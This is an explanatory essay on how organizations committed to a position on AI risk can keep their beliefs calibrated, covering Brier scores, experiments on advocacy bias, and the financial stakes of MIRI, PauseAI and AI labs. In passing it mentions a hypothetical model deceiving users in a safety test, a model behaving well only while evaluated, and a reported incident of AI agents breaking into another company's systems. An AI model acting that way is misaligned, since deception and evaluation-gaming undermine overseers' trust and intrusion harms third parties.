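# Keeping beliefs calibrated inside organizations committed to a position on AI risk

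## What calibration is, and which organizations take a position on AI risk

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Most people start out overconfident, meaning they are right less often than they say. Practice with feedback, even on trivia questions, reduces this overconfidence.

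It is hard to stay calibrated in disputes about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers, campaigners and company heads think that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Others think this fear is overblown and expect more harm from slowing the technology down. Many people on both sides work for committed organizations, meaning those whose funding, staff or public identity depends on a particular view of AI risk, whether alarmed or reassuring. Such an organization has to act on its view, usually in public and often for years, and also has to notice if the view is wrong.

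### How to measure calibration

The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Take each forecast probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

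Suppose a policy institute makes ten claims about the coming year and gives each an 80% probability. Six come true. Each of those six adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and each of the four failures adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 2.80, which divided by ten claims gives a score of 0.28. If the institute had said 60% for each claim, each success would have added 0.16 and each failure 0.36, for a score of 0.24. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the institute's 0.28.

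Overconfidence accounts for the gap between 0.28 and 0.24, which is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The remaining 0.24 comes from giving every claim the same probability, and better calibration would not remove it. A forecaster who put 90% on the six claims that came true and 10% on the four that failed would have scored 0.01. Calibration is therefore only part of forecasting well, since an organization that always quotes the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

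The institute gets its best expected Brier score by announcing the probability it believes, even though donors, voters and investors may well reward a bolder number. If it believes that a claim is 60% likely and announces some other probability *q*, its expected score on that claim is 0.24 + (*q* − 0.6)², which gets worse as *q* moves away from 0.6 in either direction.

Ten claims are too few to judge calibration reliably. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true 80% of the time would still see six or fewer successes out of ten about one time in eight, by bad luck. Sixty out of a hundred would be much harder to attribute to luck. A single belief can't be calibrated or miscalibrated in this sense, although people who argue about AI risk often call a belief "miscalibrated" when they mean they think it is wrong. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to score because nobody can build up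 a record of them.

### What people mistake for calibration

An organization can be calibrated without being neutral. PauseAI campaigns for governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, yet its *FAQ* reports that safety researchers' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%, and warns that people who join that field probably do so because they already think the danger matters. For AI researchers in general, it gives an average of about 14% and a median of 5%, and warns of the opposite bias. This is how an advocate trying to stay calibrated would present the numbers, whereas a neutral organization that had never looked into the matter could be much less calibrated.

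Honesty is easy to confuse with calibration, because people can often see that a speaker is sincere but can't see whether a long-range forecast is accurate. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left above 50%. The decision to stop saving is good evidence that Soares believes the forecast, but almost no evidence about whether the odds are right. The decade that has already passed without savings could tell us something about Soares's calibration only if we knew what probability Soares held at its start. A person can also be calibrated without being honest. For example, a lobbyist may hold well-calibrated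 beliefs in private and tell the public something else.

Moderate-sounding probabilities can be badly calibrated too. If one in ten events of some kind happens, a person who gives each a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one who says 10% gets a better score of 0.09, even though 10% may sound more extreme. Cautious-sounding forecasts about the pace of AI have sometimes been wrong. PauseAI says that one forecast had AI passing the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in 2055, and that this happened in April 2023. A miss of that size shows that a cautious tone is a poor guide to accuracy, though it doesn't show that bold forecasts are generally better.

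Finally, low confidence is a mistake whenever the evidence supports more. Saying 60% about things that happen nine times in ten is as large an error as saying 90% about things that happen six times in ten. A group can also act firmly without high confidence. PauseAI says that superintelligent AI could be months or decades away and that nobody knows which, then adds, "We should act as if we have very little time left." These statements are consistent, because the first is a belief and the second is a rule for acting under uncertainty. The group also compares AI to an airplane whose engineers give it a 14% chance of crashing. That argument, if it works at all, works at 14% and probably at 5%, though one can object that nobody needs to board a test flight, whereas stopping AI development does harm of its own. A group that relies on the argument doesn't need to believe, or tell anyone, that disaster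 is likely.

### Mission and position

An organization's mission is its goal, such as preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. Its position is a belief about facts or strategy, such as that a pause is needed to prevent one. Evidence can show that a position is wrong, but not that a goal is, at least not directly. An organization can therefore in principle change its position as often as the evidence requires without giving up its mission.

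MIRI once reversed its position on AI. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI, to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. In 2005 the institute turned to countering the technology's dangers, after its staff realized that a superintelligence might do great harm, up to human extinction. This was a large reversal, but the institute was then small and little known, with a handful of private donors, and had much less to lose by changing its mind than it has now.

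People who share a worry can also end up with opposite positions. Campos and Schiff describe how Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind was the first company with the stated mission of building AGI. Two decades after MIRI's turn, its leaders want nobody to build superintelligence, while Google DeepMind is one of the companies trying to build it.

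An organization starts to have trouble staying calibrated when its position becomes its identity. Supporters then give because of the position, recruits join because they hold it, and journalists call because they know what the organization will tell them. Evidence against the position could help the organization work out how to reach its goal, but it now threatens the organization's existence. The organization can ignore that evidence without anyone deciding to, because each person who might raise it can see the harm that doing so would cause.

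PauseAI is a borderline case. In 2026 its leaders wrote that their ultimate goal is to prevent catastrophe, that the pause is only a means to that goal, and that they would back a better one if it appeared. They also wrote that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of options and needs one clear demand. Both statements seem reasonable, but they are in tension. The group is named after its demand, and its *About Us* page describes the "same goal" that unites its volunteers as the pause itself, until developers can prove that AI is safe and keep it under democratic control. PauseAI US, the American organization, also lists the demand for a pause under "Mission".

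AI companies face the same problem. OpenAI's declared mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Someone could support that mission but reject the position that OpenAI should be the one to build AGI. An employee who came to that view would find it hard to act on it from inside the company.

### The organizations and what they have staked

**Pause groups** have mostly staked people's time and reputations. According to PauseAI, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start the organization in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Volunteers now run chapters on several continents. PauseAI operated on less than $600,000 over its first three years, and in 2026 it warned that its money would last only until October. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety and thinks the lack of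 money can keep such groups from acting when they have the chance.

PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate bodies with separate leaders. In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership over attacks on the character of people at AI companies. The dispute was about conduct, and both still want the pause, but they present the evidence differently. PauseAI US tells readers that surveys of thousands of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at one in six. That is close to the 14% average that PauseAI reports for AI researchers, but more than three times the 5% median it prints beside that average. The average is so much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A reader who sees only "1 in 6" will probably take it for the typical researcher's view.

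**MIRI** is committed to a stronger claim than the pause groups need. Yudkowsky and Soares made that claim the title of their bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. A year later, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's user name) and Sabien (2026) set out to consider how the book had aged in an online post of the same name, which they opened by giving away a thousand copies. Reviewing one's own predictions is a good habit and too rare, but writers who are recruiting readers for a cause are not the ideal judges of their own record. MIRI has since gone further into campaigning. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) describes a November advertising campaign with a video intended for cinemas, and complains that the video gives no argument for why superintelligence would threaten anyone.

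**Forecasting and evaluation non-profits**, by contrast, have a reputation for accuracy to protect. Epoch AI gathers data on trends in AI, such as computing power and test results, and publishes forecasts based on them. METR tests what AI systems can do on their own and how dangerous that might be. In August 2026 it published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite that investigation in their account of how the incident proved much worse than the first announcements had implied. Neither organization campaigns for a pause, but both are committed in a weaker sense, because demand for their work depends on people believing that AI is advancing fast and that the advance might be dangerous. METR also depends on the companies for access.

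**Coefficient Giving**, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the large funder in this field. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It recently committed $50 million over two years to a single organization, Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety work. It has staked a decade of grants on the view that AI could be catastrophic and that research and policy can lower the danger. It does not need any particular grantee to be right, and in that respect it is freer than they are. But grantees have a reason to stay close to what they think its views are, so its errors could spread widely.

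**The labs**, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models, hold that powerful AI is coming and that they should be among those who build it. They have staked far more money on their position than the other organizations in this section have on theirs. Some of their leaders do not play down the danger. In September 2026, the heads of major AI companies were calling for a "pause", according to Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026). Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, deeply distrusts these companies, but its director, Evan Greer, thought the public should believe them about the danger. A lab can consistently believe that its product is dangerous and that it should be one of the builders. Its revenue depends on the second belief, so that belief deserves more scrutiny.

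Opinion at the labs is also divided. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that workers at these companies, including senior executives, signed a request for the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need.

**Firms and investors committed to acceleration** hold the reassuring view that the larger danger lies in regulation and delay. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supplied more than $100 million to launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation. That is more than 160 times what PauseAI had to spend in three years. Despite these sums, the commitment weakened. By October 2026 Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation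 after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, Conway reportedly regretted having given, and the fund had spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act". Hashim and Irwin attribute the retreat to politics, mainly to voters who want regulation, and nothing in their account suggests that the donors had changed their estimate of the risk. On the other side, Public First, a political fund that Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws.

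All these organizations have something to lose if their position turns out to be wrong. That is a reason to check their beliefs, but it doesn't prove that any of them is mistaken. Most could not remove this pressure on their beliefs without abandoning their purpose. The question is which distortions of belief come with commitment, and which of those an organization can reduce without giving up its mission.

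## How arguing for a side changes what people believe

Organizations committed to a position spend much of their time arguing for it. Campaigners write leaflets and lobby legislators, and lab staff draft policy papers and give interviews. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have studied how arguing for a position affects people's own beliefs. Their subjects were mostly students, debaters, lawyers and forensic experts rather than people who work on AI risk, but the situations are similar enough to make the research worth examining closely.

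### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning occurs when what people want to conclude affects how they weigh evidence, usually without their noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters as they search for evidence. People who want to believe they will do well academically may remember more of their past successes than their failures, without realizing that they also know enough to support the opposite view. They feel objective because they do have evidence. Needing a justification also limits how far their wishes can bias their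 beliefs, and strong enough evidence can make them accept a conclusion they don't want.

Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with lying, honest error, and justified confidence. Liars know that what they say is false, whereas motivated reasoners believe it. An honest error, such as misreading a table or trusting a bad source, was just as likely to go in the other direction. And people can be confident, even passionate, simply because the evidence is strong.

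A useful check is to ask whether a person would have accepted the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. Suppose a safety test catches a new AI model deceiving its users. A pause campaigner cites the test at once, and the lab's spokesperson calls it artificial. If the model had passed, the campaigner might not have cited the test as reassuring, and the spokesperson might not have called it artificial. In that case, both are probably judging the test by its result.

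The test can mislead, because treating the two results differently is sometimes correct. A model that recognizes it is being evaluated might behave well only during the evaluation, so a pass can be weaker evidence than a failure. It is also reasonable to check a result more carefully when it contradicts a lot of earlier evidence. The campaigner could offer either reason, but it is much more convincing if they gave it before seeing the result.

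Earlier beliefs also make it hard to tell how arguing for a side changes people. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s objected to studies that claimed to show motivated reasoning. They argued that people might draw self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed, not because they wanted them to be true. The same doubt applies to anyone who works on AI risk. For example, most people who join a pause group were presumably worried before they joined, so we can't tell from their worry now how campaigning has affected them. To measure the effect of arguing, researchers have to assign sides at random.

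### The debating experiment

Competitive debating routinely assigns people a side at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. They tested for self-persuasion, a shift in people's own beliefs towards a side they have been given to argue. The debaters had more than two years of experience on average, and everyone knew that the sides were random.

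In each round the organizers announced a motion, for example that states should fund geoengineering aggressively, and the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Just before the speeches, they answered three sorts of question:

- **Facts.** How likely is it that a certain statement is true? The researchers chose statements that would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, they asked whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought that the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for Britain.
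- **Confidence.** How likely is it that one side will win at least half of the other debates on this motion? Leaving out the debaters' own room kept their opinion of their own skill out of the answer.
- **Charity.** How would they divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion?

The researchers paid for accuracy on the first two. Each answer earned a lottery ticket, and a debater who gave a probability *r* (in percent) won the prize with probability

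*w* = 1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. This is one minus the Brier score for that answer. A debater who said 70% had a 91% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. As with the Brier score, debaters did best by reporting what they actually believed.

At the start of the tournaments, before anyone had a side, the two groups held the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that suited its case. Their confidence differed by 5.9 points. The judges of the online debates answered the same factual questions without having a side. Compared with the judges' answers, both groups had moved about equally, so each had shifted by three or four points.

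The charity result was much weaker. The gap was about a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale before the debate, which could easily be chance, and a fifth of a step after it. Arguing for a side seems to have changed what debaters thought was true more than which causes they would support, although the researchers suspect that online debaters were short of time and careless with the charity question, which was the last and most complicated.

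The debate itself didn't bring the two sides back together, even though everyone heard the same arguments. After an hour, the gap on facts had gone from 7.2 points to 5.1. The gap on confidence, which the researchers measured again only at the online tournaments, went from 6.9 to 7.9. Neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, because the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. A day later, after they had argued about other things, about 80% of the remaining gap on facts was still there.

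Political disagreement, by contrast, shrank over the debates. Beforehand, debaters whose own politics matched a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it. That was a smaller difference than 15 minutes of preparing a randomly assigned case had produced, at least in this mostly liberal group. After the debates, the political gap was 1.4 points. Many debaters had just argued against their own politics, and Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement persists when people have to keep arguing for their side.

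Money made no clear difference. At the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set the prize at €5 or €50. The larger prize did not narrow the gap on facts. It may have narrowed the gap on confidence from 9 points to 5, but that could have been chance. The gap on facts was about 10 points among debaters with less than the median number of years in debating and about 4 among more experienced debaters, but the two groups were equally biased on confidence. The debating community also knows about the effect. Judges asked to predict the gaps guessed 10.5 points for facts and 7.7 for confidence, while the true online figures were 7.8 and about 7.

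Arguing for a side changes people's beliefs partly because they prepare one-sidedly. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and didn't correct for having searched harder for arguments on their own side. This accounts for an estimated 14% of the shift in their factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in their confidence.

Self-persuasion might also help people argue their side. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got slightly better scores from the judges, but the result is only marginally significant, and there is evidence against it from law schools. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, Eigen and Listokin (2012) studied students in mock appeals at four law schools and found that writing instructors tended to rate the most overconfident students as worse advocates. So it is unclear whether a campaign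 or a company gains anything when its spokespeople come to believe their own case more strongly.

### Forensic experts and bargainers

Forensic experts, unlike debaters, are supposed to be neutral, even though the prosecution or the defence hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers deceived some into believing that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard risk assessment tools.

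Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than did experts who thought they were working for the defence. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reported that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools. This fits Kunda's account, since a tool that leaves more to judgement gives people more room to justify the answer they want. As Murrie told Pacific Standard for *Bias in the Court*, "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun," and few of the experts would have recognized the bias in themselves.

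Arguing for a side can bias law students' predictions within an hour. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading, in groups of three with randomly assigned roles. Afterwards, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of those who had played a judge. In most groups, no more than 40 minutes had passed since the students learned their roles. Spamann notes that the 30-point gap between the two sides could arise even if 70% of the students were not biased at all.

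Spamann also doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for the effect, because the bias persists after the role and any motive have ended. People may build a coherent story from the material they were given to argue, and come to believe it. Spamann thinks the distinction matters little in practice, but it may affect the remedy. If one-sided preparation causes the bias, removing the rewards for a particular conclusion won't be enough, and people will also have to prepare the other side's case.

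Economists met the same problem when they asked why people go to court or on strike when both sides would do better to settle. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which two people read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before bargaining, each guessed how much a real judge who had read the same pages awarded, and close guesses earned a reward. On average, the motorcyclists guessed almost twice as much as the drivers, and pairs whose guesses were far apart often failed to settle. When people learned their role only after reading the file, the bias disappeared and more of them settled.

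A field study of Pennsylvania school districts found a similar pattern in real pay negotiations. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how the researchers asked school board presidents and heads of teachers' unions to list towns comparable to their own. The board presidents listed towns with low teacher salaries and the union heads listed towns with high ones. Strikes were more likely in districts where the lists overlapped little. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, since either side could have chosen its towns as a bargaining tactic without believing they were the most comparable.

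The early experiments probably overstated the size of the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the motorcycle experiment and found that learning one's role early again made settlement less common, but by much less than in the original. They called the replication a success, although their own Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. At the debating tournaments, the average effect in standard deviations was about 21% of the average across seven earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to journals preferring striking results and laboratory researchers choosing topics on which beliefs move easily. Topic also mattered at the tournaments, where the shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism,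 but almost zero on several others. The direction of the effect is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain.

### What reduces the bias

Warning people doesn't seem to reduce the bias. Just before some of the law students made their predictions, Spamann reminded them that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the bargaining experiments, people who had learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

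A more specific instruction worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students. They told half the pairs that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to write those weaknesses down before bargaining.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
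| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 was too small to distinguish from zero. The method tested is a version of "considering the opposite," in which people have to produce reasons why they might be wrong. Other researchers had found that this technique reduces overconfidence on general-knowledge questions and makes people fairer when they assess evidence against their views.

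The science writer Garth Sundem, who interviewed Loewenstein for a book, reports in the Scientific American post that listing the weaknesses in one's own case helped only a bit, which is less than the table suggests, and that writing an essay about the other side's point of view did not work. Perhaps people can write such an essay while privately thinking its arguments are bad, but find it harder to name a weakness in their own case without believing in it. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tried the list on 468 law students from twelve schools. It reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would do, but not in their views of what a fair settlement would be.

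More worryingly for committed organizations, Stark and Milyavsky report that other researchers tried the technique on practising lawyers with real cases and found no benefit. Those researchers suspected that lawyers resist it more when they have a real stake in the outcome. If they are right, the technique is less effective for people with a stake in a position, who have more need of it.

Timing may matter more than the wording of the instruction, because asking people to be fair comes too late once they have read a file as advocates. The bargainers who read the file before learning their role showed no bias. Kunda also cites experiments in which telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced errors only if they knew this before seeing the evidence.

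### Campaigners and lab spokespeople

Campaigners and company spokespeople differ from the people in these experiments in several ways, with mixed effects. First, they choose their side. A volunteer for PauseAI or a policy adviser at a lab usually agreed with the organization before joining, and may have had good reasons. The experiments suggest that arguing the case will then make that person somewhat more confident than those reasons justify, but they don't suggest that the original view was wrong.

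Campaigners and spokespeople also argue the same side for years, whereas debaters change sides from one round to the next. Researchers have measured the effect over minutes, days and a few weeks, and Schwardmann and colleagues list long-term advocacy as an open question. The tournament results suggest that the bias might accumulate, because the gap persisted on exactly the positions that people had to keep defending. But Spamann found no larger gap among students who had known their side for five days than among those who had known it for less than an hour, although the groups also differed in other ways.

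Practising lawyers are probably the closest comparison. The ABA Journal reported in *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* on a study in which 481 American lawyers stated their minimum goal in a case heading for trial and how sure they were of reaching it. As a group they were overconfident, and 44% fell short of their minimum. Lawyers with more years in practice did not forecast more accurately. Unlike lawyers, who learn how their cases end, people who warn of extinction from AI, or promise that it won't happen, may never find out whether they were right.

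Not all advocates overrate themselves, however. Lyons, McKay and Reifler, in *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, analysed interviews with 776 lobbyists in the United States and found that well-paid lobbyists based in Washington tended to overrate their own success, while those working for public interest groups tended to underrate it. The lobbyists were judging their own success, so the findings are only indirect evidence of what campaigners believe about the facts of their cause.

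If arguing for a side shifts beliefs in AI organizations about as much as it did among debaters, by three or four points on each side, the effect is too small to explain why estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 2% to 97%. It could still matter in close decisions, such as whether a test result is worrying enough to delay a release. The effect is also likely to be larger where people have more room for judgement, as it was for the forensic experts. An advocate has little freedom in reporting a model's score on a fixed set of problems, but a good deal in deciding what that score implies about the chance of losing control of AI in ten years.

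One of the easier remedies is to have people list the weakest points in their own side's case. A pause group could ask this of its spokespeople, and a lab could ask its policy staff to do it for the claim that continuing development is safe. Given the results with practising lawyers, neither should expect much from this exercise alone. It would probably help more to have staff read new evidence and write down what they think of it before anyone decides what the organization will argue.

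## Which way money, status and hope push beliefs about AI risk

Campaigners and lab staff have salaries, colleagues and reputations tied to their organization's position on AI risk. This gives them a conflict of interest, meaning a personal stake in a judgement they are supposed to make on the evidence. Almost everyone who works on AI risk has such a conflict, but the stakes vary considerably in size, and some push beliefs in a different direction from the one critics assume.

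### What lab staff stand to gain

Pay at the labs is high, and much of it comes as shares in the company. In late 2025, Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. In November 2026, it went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of its employees will become millionaires as they sell their stock. An employee who concludes that Anthropic should stop building larger models is also concluding that their own shares should be worth much less.

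Pride matters too, since few people want to believe that their best work is dangerous. Many lab staff also think that if they stopped, a less careful rival would carry on. That may be true, and it is probably the best argument for a safety-minded lab to exist. It is also a convenient belief, because there is nearly always a less careful rival to point to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic told investors, in the registration document it filed before selling shares, that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to improve AI. Worry about rivals and the pursuit of profit are thus reasons to do the same thing, and staff may never have to find out which one motivates them.

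Some critics think money pushes the labs towards alarm, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful and therefore valuable. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in a filing written for investors, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If alarm attracted investors, one would expect more of it there, although a single filing can't settle the matter.

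### What safety and pause groups stand to gain

A common argument about MIRI goes as follows. It pays Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. If they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would stop and both would lose their jobs, and their experience would be hard to use anywhere else.

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists 2024 pay of $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares. Yudkowsky's pay had more than tripled from $188,233 in 2022, according to Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a page that collects figures from tax filings.

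The dependence on donors is less clear. MIRI received $595,907 in contributions in 2024, slightly less than it paid Yudkowsky alone, and spent $6.5 million. It covered most of the gap from savings and ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million, enough for more than two years of spending at that rate. Neither man would have lost his salary immediately if donations had stopped, though earlier donors presumably supplied much of those savings because they shared MIRI's worries.

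What Soares and Yudkowsky could earn elsewhere also matters. Soares was a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could probably earn more by going back to industry, so money may well push him away from alarm. Yudkowsky's prospects are harder to judge. Some defenders think a lab would pay him more than $10 million a year, while some critics doubt that he could do an entry-level research job at one.

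Yudkowsky's own answer is that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from his MIRI salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He adds that he has already changed MIRI's direction twice and kept his job. The first time, MIRI turned away from speeding up AI, a change he says he first raised in 2001 with the main financial supporter of that work. The second came in the early 2020s, when he announced that technical safety research would not be finished in time and MIRI turned to warning the public. This is decent evidence that MIRI's funders tolerate changes of mind, but both changes were towards greater alarm, and critics claim that donors would not pay for a change in the other direction.

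Having only a few funders can make it easier or harder for a group to change its position. A group with one main donor can explain the change in a single conversation, as Yudkowsky did, whereas a group with thousands of small donors who gave because of its position can't talk to each of them. But if the main donor is unpersuaded, the group may have no other source of funding. Staff who know this have a reason not to raise the subject, even if the donor would have listened.

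Status among peers probably influences beliefs as much as money does. Campaigners who have said for years that AI could kill everyone want to be proved right, and their friends often hold the same view. A campaigner who comes to doubt it risks losing those friends' respect as well as a job. Lab staff face the same pressure from colleagues who believe in what they are building.

Labs and safety groups also both benefit from the belief that AI matters enormously. METR's pay for senior researchers has gone up to $450,000, far more than most charities offer. A researcher who decided that AI was an ordinary technology, neither very dangerous nor very useful, would have trouble finding similar pay on either side. Arguments between the two sides are therefore unlikely to expose an error they share.

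### Hope, and the evidence on stakes

Many people who fear AI also hope it will cure diseases and delay death. They tend to like technology and would be relieved to learn that AI was safe. Some of them conclude that wishful thinking about AI must, on balance, push people towards believing it is safe, and that their own alarm is more credible because they are alarmed despite wanting AI to be safe.

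That conclusion assumes that people bend the evidence towards whatever would make them happy. Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this assumption on more than 1,500 people. One question asked what percentage of children with a severe form of leukaemia survive at least five years. Participants gave a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from one of two sources, chosen at random. One source was always right and the other always wrong, and participants judged how likely it was that their message came from the accurate one.

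Participants considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, so they could learn nothing about the source from the message. An unbiased person would answer 50% in either case. Someone prone to wishful thinking would trust the source more when it reported that more children survived.

On average, participants did not favour good news. They rated it 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference that could easily be chance. The same method did detect other biases. People rated news as 5.3 points more likely to be true when it favoured their political party, and 8.5 points more likely when it indicated that they had done better on a task than they thought.

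Thaler's good news was about matters such as infant mortality and global poverty, which hardly affected the participants. An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, and Thaler cites earlier research in which people were too optimistic about their own futures, so hope could still distort beliefs about AI. But the biases Thaler did find came from loyalty to a group and pride in one's own performance. Both are common in labs and safety groups, so they are more likely than hope to bias beliefs there.

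The evidence on money is mixed. The forensic experts who leaned towards the side they thought was paying them are the closest parallel to salaried staff. But the larger cash prize at the debating tournaments made no clear difference, and Thaler cites work by Barron (2020) suggesting that a financial stake in the answer may not be enough to produce motivated reasoning. The results may differ because the forensic experts had a client as well as a fee. If so, a salary may distort judgement mainly through the employer and colleagues who come with it, and giving up the money while keeping the job would remove only part of the bias.

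### What a charge of motive can show

The person who brought up MIRI's salaries in the argument above was answering a complaint about Mechanize, a startup whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. Its founders had written an essay criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and a reader found their arguments reasonable but could not take them in good faith, given what the founders stood to gain. The person mentioned the salaries to show that anyone could make the same complaint about MIRI, and did not claim that money explained Yudkowsky's views.

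It is too easy to explain away someone's estimate of AI risk by pointing to their motives. A critic can attribute a safety researcher's high estimate to donations and a low one to hope, or a lab employee's low estimate to equity and a high one to marketing. Since the critic can find a motive for any of these estimates, finding one is no evidence that the estimate is wrong.

People accused of bias often reply that their views came first. One of Mechanize's founders points to hundreds of comments and posts skeptical of the case for AI risk, going back to at least 2023, before the company existed. Yudkowsky was worried about AI roughly two decades before he earned $600,000 a year. These dates are good evidence that money did not create the beliefs, but weaker evidence that it isn't helping to preserve them now that giving them up would cost more.

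A motive is still a good reason to check a claim, particularly when outsiders would otherwise have to take it on trust. The Mechanize essay claimed that the book offered no meaningful empirical evidence for its view. Anyone can test that by reading the book, and the reader who distrusted the founders later disputed it, citing cases of AI systems behaving in strange and disturbing ways. If a lab announces that an unreleased model has passed its internal safety tests, outsiders can't check, and the lab's stake in the result is a reason to ask for the data. The motive doesn't show that the claim is false in either case. The same reader compared companies like Mechanize to tobacco companies, but the profits of tobacco companies alone would not have shown that they were wrong. People distrust them because independent research showed that smoking kills and because the companies have a record of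 deception.

Accusations of biased motives may fit both sides without being equally serious. To compare them, it helps to ask how much a person would lose by changing their mind. If Mechanize succeeds, its founders could become billionaires, while Yudkowsky and Soares might be able to match their salaries elsewhere. Dollar figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, since a second hundred million changes a person's life less than the first few hundred thousand. Even so, the founders have more reason to ask others to check their work.

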